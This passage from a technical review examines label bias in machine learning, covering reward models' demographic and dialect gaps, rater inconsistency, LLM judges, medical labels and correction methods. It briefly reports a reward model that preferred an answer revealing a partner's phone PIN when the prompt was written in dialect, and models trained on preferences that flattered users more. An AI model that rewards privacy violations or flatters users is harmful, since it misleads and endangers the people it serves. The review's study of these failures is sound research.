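Li and colleagues tested nine reward models on the PRISM data. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the participant had rated higher. They calculated how often this happened in each group, then subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest group's. The table gives the range of these differences across the nine models.

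| Participants grouped by | Gap between highest and lowest group, in percentage points | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The largest gaps probably overstate the problem. With many groups, some of them small, the highest and lowest will be far apart partly by chance. The significance test seems to treat every pair of answers as independent, although each participant supplied many pairs. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less with one group because that group asked about harder or more divisive subjects.

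How often a reward model agrees with a group also depends on how consistently the group's members choose. Suppose two groups want the same things, and the model agrees with 70 percent of each group's considered choices. If people in one group choose at random a quarter of the time, the model will agree with only 65 percent of that group's choices.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with opinion polls of Americans. The polls covered 493 questions and 60 groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and turned the scores into percentages with the formula

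share for an answer = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the answers)

The match between a reward model and a group is 1 if these percentages equal the group's, and 0 if they are as different as possible. The match depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of the groups, from best match to worst, was similar for the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the polls. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

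This order may not mean that reward models share those groups' opinions, because the formula is sensitive to how far apart a model's scores are. With two answers it gives the same results as the Bradley–Terry formula: 73 and 27 percent if the scores differ by 1, and 95 and 5 percent if they differ by 3. Two reward models with these gaps prefer the same answer, but they match different groups:

| Group's opinion | Match when scores differ by 1 | Match when scores differ by 3 |
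|---|---|---|
| 60% choose the first answer | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 90% choose the first answer | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A reward model that gives similar scores to different answers will match groups whose opinions are evenly split. If people with less education are more divided on most questions, they could be the closest match for every such model.

*Rejected Dialects* tested reward models on African American Language, which the earlier work on toxicity calls African American English. The researchers took a standard test, in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. The average accuracy of 17 reward models fell by 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them and ranged from 1 to 7 points. In one case, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question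 was in mainstream English, but when the word "is" was missing, it preferred an answer that gave the PIN.

All 17 models also scored the original texts above the rewritten ones, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0 means no difference. This could be a bias against the dialect or against awkward writing, since the software rewrites texts by fixed rules, which can produce awkward sentences. The researchers repeated the comparison with texts that people wrote in the dialect and other people translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test has weaknesses too, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't usually score. The results are fair evidence that dialect makes reward models less accurate, but not that the models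 generally score it lower.

### Do the raters cause these gaps?

Li and colleagues suggest that reward models favour some regions because companies hire most of their raters there, but they did not test this. They report that two reward models built on the same language model had different gaps after training on different preference data. For religion, the gap was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other. The preference data therefore seem to matter, but data sets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters.

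A direct test has to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a shared pool of 1,761, all responding to prompts about gender. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservative raters found them more emotionally aware than liberal raters did, and Black raters found them more emotionally aware than white raters did.

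The researchers trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings per group. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. They also trained models on the same people's toxicity ratings, varying how they recorded or combined the ratings.

| What differed in training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the trained models |
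|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |

Changing the raters had an effect of about 3 to 5 percentage points, but only on the quality they had rated, so a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

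Replacing the majority vote had a larger effect than changing the raters. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though averaging leaves one label per answer, just as a vote does. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many training examples, but this probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference between groups is due to chance. All seven base models learned from the same raters, so their agreement doesn't show whether another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. Randomly dividing the raters into two groups and training a model on each group's ratings would show how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

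Another experiment tested whether ratings of neutral conversations can teach a model national opinions. The researchers selected PRISM conversations that had no set topic, taking about 600 comparisons each from participants in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They trained a small language model on each country's comparisons and asked the four models questions from international opinion surveys. No model matched its own country's opinions reliably better than it matched those of the other countries. A classifier used writing style to tell the American-trained model from the British-trained one and was right 53 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

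All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. This was true whichever country the raters came from, so a likely cause is the text the base model was originally trained on. But the base model had only half a billion parameters, and the surveys had fewer questions with answers from Chile and Mexico. A larger experiment might find an effect of the raters' country that this one missed.

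National differences are easier to find when the comparisons are about values. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models on the *PLURAL* comparisons for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, then tested them against a separate survey of managers in each country that scores national cultures on nine scales. Training reduced the average error by 16 percent (Japan) to 28 percent (India). People in India and Japan picked the trained model's answers as more typical of their country about 70 percent of the time, but the result for Brazil was not statistically significant.

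Yet the five models remained much more alike than the countries. They kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the national profiles, so part of the improvement may be a shift that all five shared. A simpler training method, which imitates the preferred answers without comparing them to rejected ones, kept 30 percent. So some of the similarity comes from how developers train on preferences, and hiring different raters would not remove it.

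### What raters get to choose from

Raters can only express a preference if the answers they see differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and that choice enters the data as a preference for it.

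This seems to happen often. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 percent of cases. When they told the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had a language model rate the answers, always preferring one value, such as tradition. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed that value little more often than the originals did. The same was true of PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models. When a single model wrote deliberately varied answers, models trained on them beat the originals in 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The artificial rater was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the answers. A company could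 therefore hire raters from every country and still learn little about their values if it showed them four similar replies.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, gives some idea of how much individual preferences add. In the study, 530 of the original participants tried four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from all the PRISM ratings together, and another had also learned each participant's own preferences. People liked both better than a generic model, but they liked the personal version only slightly more than the pooled one.

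This could mean that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. It could also mean that PRISM has too little data on each person, since half the participants made 19 comparisons or fewer, often between answers with similar values. Some of the preferences people shared were not obviously good for them. Both trained models flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them, and participants rewarded this in a short test.

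### What the recorded choices contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences in seven data sets without choosing in advance which ones to test. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network found 32 recurring kinds of difference in each data set, and a language model described them in words. Finally, they estimated how much each kind of difference changed an answer's chance of being chosen, compared with an answer of the same length.

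The data sets contradict one another. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes and informal language helped on Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Developers often combine such data sets, so a reward model may learn to reward and punish the same behaviour.

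Visitors to LMArena vote on replies to their own requests, whereas Anthropic's raters often had instructions to judge harmlessness. We therefore can't conclude that the visitors care less about safety than the raters did.

Movva and colleagues also compared PRISM with Community Alignment, which gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about their values. The answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss the subject, while those in Community Alignment differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget travel. The raters' choices can't explain this contrast, because the method finds these differences before it uses any of the choices. The likely reason is that the two teams produced the answers in different ways.

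All these studies assume that a recorded choice reflects something the rater wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found 683 cases in PRISM where a participant had rated nearly identical prompts and answers. In 20 percent of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

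A second data set, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts were different wordings of the same request, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Not all of this inconsistency shows a lack of preferences. PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side, so they might reasonably give the same greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a warmer one. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids some of this problem.

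Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. They conclude that unstable ratings make content look less harmful than people really think it is.

Another explanation is that choosing the most consistent raters may favour strict ones, because someone who gives almost every prompt a score above 90 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. That alone could change the verdicts. The researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings works better.

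Raters' demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency. Careless or undecided raters are therefore unlikely to be concentrated in one large group, which makes random choice a less convincing explanation for the gaps between groups in reward models. Consistency checks would also miss disagreement between groups about what the question means. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative and raters who take it to mean comforting can both be perfectly consistent.

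### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers. Raters' backgrounds then matter less directly, but the model may still agree with some people more than others. In 2024 Rajiv Movva, Pang Wei Koh and Emma Pierson, who had led the knee study, compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those in the DICES chatbot data. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the typical human rater. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some demographic groups than with others.

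A rater whose judgments are close to the average can still fail to reflect a minority's views, and the experiment by Ali and colleagues shows how this could go unnoticed. GPT-4o-mini gave their models lower scores for emotional awareness when the models had learned from conservative or Black raters, even though those raters had found the answers more emotionally aware. Those raters' judgments may have been less useful for training, or GPT-4o-mini may have applied standards closer to those of liberal and white raters. Asking people from each group to score the trained models would help separate these explanations.

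Some developers instead ask a model to answer as a particular person would. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it repeat the whole experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones did. But they predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own repeated choices did, and the position of an answer on the screen influenced them more. They also raised different subjects from the people they imitated and were far more like one another. A simulated panel could therefore match the public's mix of ages, countries and religions and still miss much of the public's disagreement.

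## How can the fault be found when the test labels share it?

Developers usually test a model on labels from the same source as its training labels, so both sets share any fault in that source. The table compares a model that is always correct with a model that copies the labels, including their faults.

| The patient is really | The test label | The correct model counts as | The copying model counts as |
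|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | Right | Right |
| Ill | Healthy | Wrong | Right |
| Healthy | Ill | Wrong | Right |
| Healthy | Healthy | Right | Right |

A model that reproduces every test label, including the wrong ones, scores 100 percent, while a model that gives the correct answers loses marks for every wrong label. This problem complicated the dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays, and it affects any cut-off that developers choose using faulty labels.

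Parikh and colleagues measured the effect in their experiment on face photographs, where they shrank the outlines around women's faces but not men's. They scored a model by the area inside both its outline and the label's, divided by the area inside either. The table shows how many percentage points lower the model scored on women than on men.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the faulty outlines | Gap measured with the original outlines |
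|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the model couldn't predict which ones, so its outlines differed from many of the labels. When all of them were shrunk, it learned to draw small outlines around women's faces. Its outlines then matched the labels nearly as well for women as for men, although its real performance on women was at its worst.

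The team also trained a corrected model on the half-shrunk outlines, which reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. But the gap measured with the faulty outlines rose from 11.5 to 12.0, so a developer who had only those outlines would have concluded that the correction had failed.

### Two causes, one data set

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because different causes can produce identical data. Jones and colleagues show this with pairs of medical examples, one fair and one unfair. In one pair, the fair example is osteoporosis diagnoses that take account of a patient's age, and the unfair one is chest X-ray labels that are less accurate for Spanish reports. Suppose each data set has 100 scans from each of two groups, all with the same visible signs.

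| Data set | Labelled ill, first group | Labelled ill, second group | Really ill, first group | Really ill, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis, older and younger patients | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Chest disease, English and Spanish reports | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

A real data set doesn't have the last two columns. Without those columns the two rows are the same, and so is every statistic calculated from them. A model that gives the second group lower scores is right about osteoporosis and wrong about chest disease. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how the clinics produced the labels.

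Data can sometimes rule out an explanation. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which data sets could result from label bias if both groups really had the same rate of positive cases. Of two example data sets, one probably couldn't have arisen this way and the other could. This doesn't show that label bias produced the second data set, and the calculation assumes that the true rates are equal.

### Why every fairness measure needs an assumption

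Suppose a model gives every patient in the table's first group a score of 0.8 and every patient in the second 0.5. It is well calibrated for both groups, meaning its scores match the share of patients with a positive label. With a cut-off of 0.6, it flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It therefore fails a test of demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group.

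These results are the same for both data sets, so each measure leads to the wrong conclusion about one of them. Calibration is a good guide for osteoporosis, where the labels are right, but demographic parity is a better guide for chest disease, where the groups are equally ill. Jones and colleagues conclude that choosing a fairness measure requires assumptions about how the data arose and which differences between groups a model should preserve.

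Many metrics, including equal recall, rely on the test labels being correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observed that papers on such metrics often acknowledged that labels might be biased but rarely measured the bias.

The measures are hard to interpret even when the labels are correct. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed six ways groups can differ, such as in how common a disease is or how it looks. In all six situations, a model that knows each person's group and makes the best possible predictions is equally calibrated across groups, but none of the six guarantees equal recall. A gap in recall therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. In the experiment with faces, the absence of a gap wouldn't have proved that the model was good either.

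### Evidence from outside the labels

The most direct check is to measure the target condition in another way. Arterial blood samples revealed low oxygen levels that oximeters missed, and UK Biobank's blood tests found diseases that were absent from medical records. If researchers measure a random sample of each group, they can estimate how often the labels are wrong in each. If 5 percent of a group is ill, they need to test about 2,000 people to find 100 who are ill. With those 100, an estimated recall of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points.

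A second measurement can also be wrong for the same group, as the HbA1c test may be for Black and South Asian people. If it is done only on patients whose doctors already suspected disease, as biopsies are, it can't reveal the cases doctors overlooked.

Researchers can also check the labels against what later happens to people. The Edinburgh troponin study followed the women whom the older test had missed, and their later heart attacks and deaths suggested that the old label had left out something important. But later events also depend on care. If one group gets worse treatment, more of its members will die at the same severity of illness, and its labels will seem to have missed more than they did. Other outcomes can repeat the original fault, as re-arrests do when police keep patrolling one neighbourhood more heavily.

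Experts can reread a sample of cases without seeing the original labels. This is a good way to find carelessness, software errors and uneven standards, and Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data by one consistent policy when they suspect an annotation disparity. But rereading doesn't test the policy itself, so rereading knee X-rays by the standard grade wouldn't reveal a source of pain that the grade leaves out. Experts may also share the weaknesses of the people they are checking, such as dermatologists' lower accuracy on dark skin.

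### Several proxies at once

When nobody can measure a condition, researchers may still have several proxies for it. Mhasawade and colleagues worked out what one can learn from these proxies about whether a model is equally calibrated for the condition itself, meaning that patients with the same score are equally likely to have it, whatever their group.

For example, suppose that 30 percent of group A's patients with a certain score are ill, compared with 50 percent of group B's. An unbiased proxy is positive for 70 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people in both groups. It will be positive for 28 percent of these patients in A and 40 percent in B. In general, for an unbiased proxy,

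gap in the proxy = (recall − false alarm rate) × gap in the truth

Here the false alarm rate is the share of healthy people for whom the proxy is positive, so the gap in the proxy is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. If there is no real gap, an unbiased proxy will show one only by chance, so a gap in the proxy is evidence of a real one. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that no real gap exists, because a poor proxy can hide one. If a proxy is positive for 40 percent of ill people and 30 percent of healthy people, the same 20-point gap shrinks to 2 points, which is easy to miss.

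In a simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on a biased proxy for the truth. The model seemed fair when they tested it against that proxy, but not when they tested it against the truth or either of two unbiased proxies. The gap between groups was smaller with the noisier unbiased proxy. On a synthetic version of the health-cost data, giving the model each patient's race evened out costs between racial groups at the same score, but widened the gap in chronic conditions, which they treated as an unbiased proxy for need.

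The method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify one without expert knowledge. If two informative proxies disagree about whether a model is fair, at least one of them is probably biased, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree, they may have the same fault, as spending and recorded chronic conditions do for patients who rarely see a doctor.

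### Differential item functioning

Designers of school and university tests have a similar problem. If one group answers a question correctly less often, the question may be unfair, or the group may know less about the subject. To separate these explanations, designers compare people of equal ability. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if such people have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. There is no DIF if

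P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

This is the same requirement as in Mhasawade and colleagues' test for an unbiased label, with ability replacing the target condition and the answer replacing the label.

Since nobody can observe ability directly, test designers usually match people by total score. Suppose that among pupils who got 20 of 40 questions right, 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other answered a certain question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1.5 to 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, a standard method, combines these ratios across all total scores. If the result is far from 1, people review the question. They may decide to keep it, because a question can show differential item functioning (DIF) when it tests a second skill that belongs in the test.

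DIF analysis can find a question that is unfair compared with the rest of the test, but it can't find a test that is unfair throughout, because it matches pupils by their total score on the same questions. One unfair question out of 40 hardly changes the total. But suppose every question is harder for one group, so that its pupils score 20 when equally able pupils in the other group score 24. Matching pupils who scored 20 then compares abler pupils in the first group with less able pupils in the second. If the questions are all unfair to a similar degree, these pupils will do about equally well on each one, and no question will stand out.

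The same would happen with medical records. Researchers could match patients on their other recorded illnesses to find out whether doctors miss diabetes more often in one group. If doctors also miss the other illnesses in that group, its patients will be sicker than their matches, and the diabetes records may look fair.

### An audit of image outlines

Parikh and colleagues designed an audit that uses only the existing labels. It adapts *confident learning*, a method that looks for labels with which a model confidently disagrees, to outlines drawn on images. The audit has five steps:

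1. Divide the images into five parts, train a model on four of them and use it to predict the fifth. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that didn't train on its label.
2. Set a standard for confidence. The model gives each pixel a probability of being inside the object. The average of this probability over all pixels labelled "inside" is the cut-off for being confident that a pixel is inside. Calculate a cut-off for "outside" in the same way.
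3. Mark each pixel where the model confidently disagrees with the label.
4. For each image, divide the number of marked pixels by the number inside either the label's outline or the model's. The average over a group's images is its estimated error rate.
5. Find the direction of the errors. Subtract the marked pixels that the label leaves out from those that it includes, and divide by the same number as before.

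Suppose the model's outline and the label's outline together cover 1,000 pixels. The model confidently includes 100 pixels that the label leaves out, and confidently excludes 20 that the label includes. The estimated error rate is 12 percent and the direction is −8 percent, which suggests that the label's outline is too tight.

In the experiment with faces, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1 percent before the researchers changed any outlines to 9.3 percent after they shrank a quarter of them and 15.0 percent after they shrank half. The rate for men stayed at about 3 percent. The direction for women was negative, as expected for outlines that are too tight.

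When the researchers had shrunk all the women's outlines, however, the estimated error rate for women and men together fell to 3.1 percent, from 7.6 percent when half the women's outlines were faulty. The model had learned to draw the small outlines, so its predictions no longer differed from them. When the researchers compared the predictions with the original outlines instead, the error rate for women was 18.4 percent. Even a small set of verified labels can therefore reveal a fault that the audit misses.

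The audit also missed a subtler fault. The researchers tinted some microscope images of cells and gave the tinted ones looser outlines, about 4 percent larger on average. The estimated error rate for tinted images was 10.2 percent before the change and 10.0 percent after it.

In photographs of skin lesions, before the researchers had changed anything, the audit estimated an error rate of 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin. People may outline lesions less accurately on darker skin, or those images may be harder for the model. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Parikh and colleagues caution that, without verified outlines, the model's confident disagreement with the existing ones may come from its own systematic errors, and they treat the results as signs of possible label bias, not as measurements of it.

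A model that is only overconfident is less of a problem, because the confidence cut-offs adjust. When the team made the model's probabilities much more extreme or much more moderate, the number of marked pixels stayed at about 18.9 million and varied by fewer than 20. But this adjustment doesn't help when a model makes wrong predictions with high confidence for one group.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) search for label errors by estimating how much each training example affects a model's predictions. They flipped 20 percent of the labels for one class in the CheXpert chest X-rays, and the mislabelled images consistently had more influence. In this test, as in Parikh's more successful ones, most of the labels were still right, so the wrong ones stood out. If a criterion misses one form of a disease every time, there are no correctly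 labelled cases of that form to compare with the mislabelled ones.

### What equal calibration can show

Ordinary training tends to make a model equally calibrated across groups, but only for the labels it is trained on. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that differences in calibration shrink as a model approaches the best possible predictions of its labels, if the input roughly reveals each person's group.

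Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove what this implies when the labels are biased. With two possible labels, their argument comes down to an equation for the patients in one group who have the same score:

share labelled ill = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × share really ill

Here *r* is the labels' recall in that group and *f* is the share of its healthy people who are labelled ill. Suppose that 28 percent of the patients with a certain score are labelled ill in each group, so the model looks fair. Of the people who are ill, 70 percent are labelled ill in group A but only 50 percent in group B. Of the people who are healthy, 10 percent are labelled ill in each group. Solving the equation shows that 30 percent of the patients with this score are really ill in A and 45 percent in B.

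If the labels have the same error rates in every group, a model that is equally calibrated for the labels is also equally calibrated for the truth. If the rates differ, equal calibration for the labels generally means unequal calibration for the truth. In the example, the only exception is a score at which nobody is ill. The proof requires the labels to carry some information, so *r* and *f* must differ.

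Developers who know the error rates in each group can therefore calculate the true gap from biased data alone. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, developers generally cannot learn those rates from the same data without further information or assumptions. In the example, equal error rates would explain the 28 percent figure in both groups just as well.

They also used the error rates to train fairer models, testing the method on eight data sets. In one comparison, using income data with artificial label errors, the average distance between each group's calibration curve and the overall curve fell from 3.8 to 1.9 percentage points. For a model trained on correct labels, the distance was 0.3 points. These results relied on knowing the true error rates and on having correct labels to choose between versions of the model. Choosing with faulty labels gave worse results. When the researchers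 estimated the error rates by confident learning, the gaps still generally shrank, but the gains in performance were limited.

The proof also assumes, as is usual, that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on how the illness looks. The earlier example of a disease with two forms violates this assumption, because the labels in group B identified everyone with sign M and nobody with sign F. Correcting for a recall of 40 percent would raise the probability of illness for people with sign M from 1 to 2.5, which is impossible, and leave it at zero for people with sign F. An analyst could tell from the impossible number here that the assumption was false. In real data, where signs are less certain, the corrected probabilities could all look plausible, and people with sign F would still appear healthy.

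## What corrects it, and what does each correction cost?

If a criterion misses one group's form of a disease, the most reliable correction is to find a better measure and train on that. In the health-cost study, changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of top-ranked patients. But a new target can have its own faults. For example, the network that Pierson's team trained on knee pain may have partly learned to recognise race.

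If the criterion is sound but people apply it unevenly, relabelling by one consistent rule can be enough, much as a rubric was for the teachers in Quinn's experiment. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that has unreliable labels for features such as whether the mouth is slightly open. Training on a cleaned version of these labels improved a model's F1 score by about 10 percent. The researchers also tried to get this gain without new labels, by assuming that the errors depended on whether a face was smiling, was blurred or had high cheekbones, but they recovered only part of it.

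Relabelling is expensive, so a developer might recheck only a sample. In the worked example, the records listed everyone with sign F as healthy. Suppose experts correct a random tenth of a larger data set of this kind. About a tenth of the people with sign F will then have a positive label, so the model will score them at about 0.1 and still classify them as healthy. But healthy people score 0, so the developer can now find the people with sign F by lowering the cut-off or giving the rechecked records more weight.

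### More records with the old labels

As in the worked example, collecting more cases from the missed group doesn't help if doctors label them all by the old criterion.

Extra records can even do harm when the missed cases are random. In the version of the worked example where nothing revealed a person's group, the correct labels of group A's 160 ill people outweighed the wrong ones in group B. If B has *n* ill people and the records miss 60 percent of them, the share of people with sign M who have a positive label is

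(160 + 0.4*n*) / (160 + *n*)

With B's original 40 ill people, this is 0.88. It falls to 0.70 when B is as large as A. Once B is more than five times as large as A, it drops below 0.5, and the model misses every ill person in both groups.

Ceccon and colleagues point out that influential laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act, treat representation as central to preventing discrimination. A company that collects more representative data to comply could end up with a worse model.

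### Giving some records more weight

Developers who can't relabel their data can change how much each record counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose a method that leaves the labels as they are. They see this as a legal advantage, since a court might regard altered labels as falsified data. When the aim is to flag the same share of each group, the method has four steps:

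1. Train a model with every record counting equally.
2. Compare the share of the disadvantaged group that the model flags with the share of all people that it flags.
3. If the group's share is lower, give its positive labels more weight and its negative labels less.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the shares match.

In the earlier example of label bias, 60 of 100 patients with a certain kind of scan were ill, but only 42 had a positive label. Weighting each positive label 2.07 times as much as each negative one raises the model's best score for these patients from 0.42 to 0.60.

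The method assumes that labellers tried to be accurate, so the labels are as close to the truth as their bias allows. Under this assumption, a single weight corrects every score in the group. But if the records miss a random 30 percent of ill people, as in the example, patients with a 90 percent chance of being ill need a weight of 5.3, while those with a 20 percent chance need 1.5. A single weight can then correct the decisions at a chosen cut-off, but it leaves many of the scores wrong.

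The method also assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness rule. A rule that flags an equal share of each group would therefore suit the chest X-rays with Spanish reports but not the osteoporosis diagnoses.

Jiang and Nachum tested the reweighting method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images to "2". Accuracy measured against the correct labels was 88.2 percent with ordinary training, 96.2 percent with reweighting and 97.9 percent with training on the true labels. But the researchers gave the method the proportion of digits that should be 2s, 10 percent, and developers rarely know the true rate.

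The loss of accuracy is harder to measure on real data. On a data set about crime in American communities, reweighting reduced the measure of unequal flagging from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6 to 30.1 percent. The researchers counted errors against the original labels, which they assumed were biased, so some of the extra errors may be corrections. The test can't measure how many.

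### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

Another approach is to require the model to have the same recall in each group, a rule called equal opportunity. Constraints usually reduce accuracy, but *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that this one can increase it when the labels are biased. Under the paper's conditions, the model that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels while satisfying the constraint is also the most accurate on the true labels.

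The proof relies on the fact that random omissions leave a model's measured recall unchanged. Suppose a model finds 80 of the 100 ill people in group B, and the records list only 40 of the 100, chosen at random. The model will find about 32 of those 40, which is still 80 percent. The best model therefore still passes the test.

The constraint also rules out the mistake of classifying everyone in B as healthy, which ordinary training made in the worked example with random omissions and visible groups. With the constraint, a model that flags nobody in B must also flag nobody in A, which would contradict 176 positive labels. Flagging everyone with sign M contradicts only the 24 wrong labels in B. Constrained training therefore produces a model that flags everyone with sign M, including every ill person.

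The theorem requires unlimited data and a model that can tell the groups apart. The best possible model must flag the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in both. If label bias is the only fault, the remaining condition simplifies to

2*bm*(1 − *e*) < 1 − 2*e*

where *b* is group B's share of the population, *m* is the share of its positive cases that the records miss, and *e* is the error rate of the best possible model. In the worked example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 1. The condition fails if B is half the population, the records miss 60 percent of its cases and the best model is wrong 30 percent of the time. The constrained model would then flag nobody in either group. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model is itself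 fair and robust.

Equalised odds, a stricter constraint, also requires equal rates of false alarms. The best model looks unfair under this rule because ill people in B who are recorded as healthy count as false alarms when the model correctly flags them.

The equal-recall constraint can work where reweighting fails. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B are ill, but the records label half of them healthy, and 200 of the 300 healthy people are missing from the data. Of the 200 people left, 50 are labeled ill, or 25 percent. If a quarter of group A is also ill, the two rates match, so reweighting, which compares them, will change nothing. The constraint can still recover the best model.

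Neither method can find people with sign F. A developer can't give these people's positive labels more weight because they have none. The constraint doesn't help either, because the faulty model already satisfies it by finding every *recorded* case in both groups.

### Learning from untested patients

If the records treat untested patients as healthy, a developer knows which negative labels are doubtful. Chang and Wiens use this information in an algorithm with five steps:

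1. Train a model on the tested patients to estimate each person's chance of being ill.
2. Train another model to estimate each person's chance of being tested, using their group as well as their medical information.
3. Keep the results of the tested patients, and give each untested patient the first model's estimate as a provisional label.
4. Retrain the first model on everyone. Penalise it if its chance of illness multiplied by the chance of testing disagrees with the recorded label.
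5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, especially the kinds of patient whom doctors usually test. As a result, patients from an undertested group move up the ranking.

In the simulation described earlier, the new algorithm had a median AUC of 0.787, far better than a model that treated untested patients as healthy but slightly worse than the 0.815 of a model trained only on tested patients. It was more reliable than the latter, with an AUC of 0.768 in the least favourable version of the simulation, compared with 0.623. Among models with similar AUCs, it also tended to perform more equally across groups.

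The researchers also used records from 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis. Doctors had tested about 90 percent of them, so the researchers could hide results according to invented testing rules. The algorithm's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results, though both are weak. Three alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and white patients, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance, so a small gap alone doesn't justify choosing a method.

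The algorithm assumes that, among patients with the same medical information, group affects testing but not illness. It also can't correct the model's initial guess for patients whom doctors never test, because their chance of being tested is zero and the penalty therefore has no effect.

### Drawing every outline in one style

Parikh and colleagues tested several corrections on image outlines, where the errors are usually at the edge of the object and not scattered at random. Their own method lets a network learn a separate drawing style for each group. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. For each group, the network learns a scale γ and a shift δ for every feature:

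adjusted feature = γ × feature + δ

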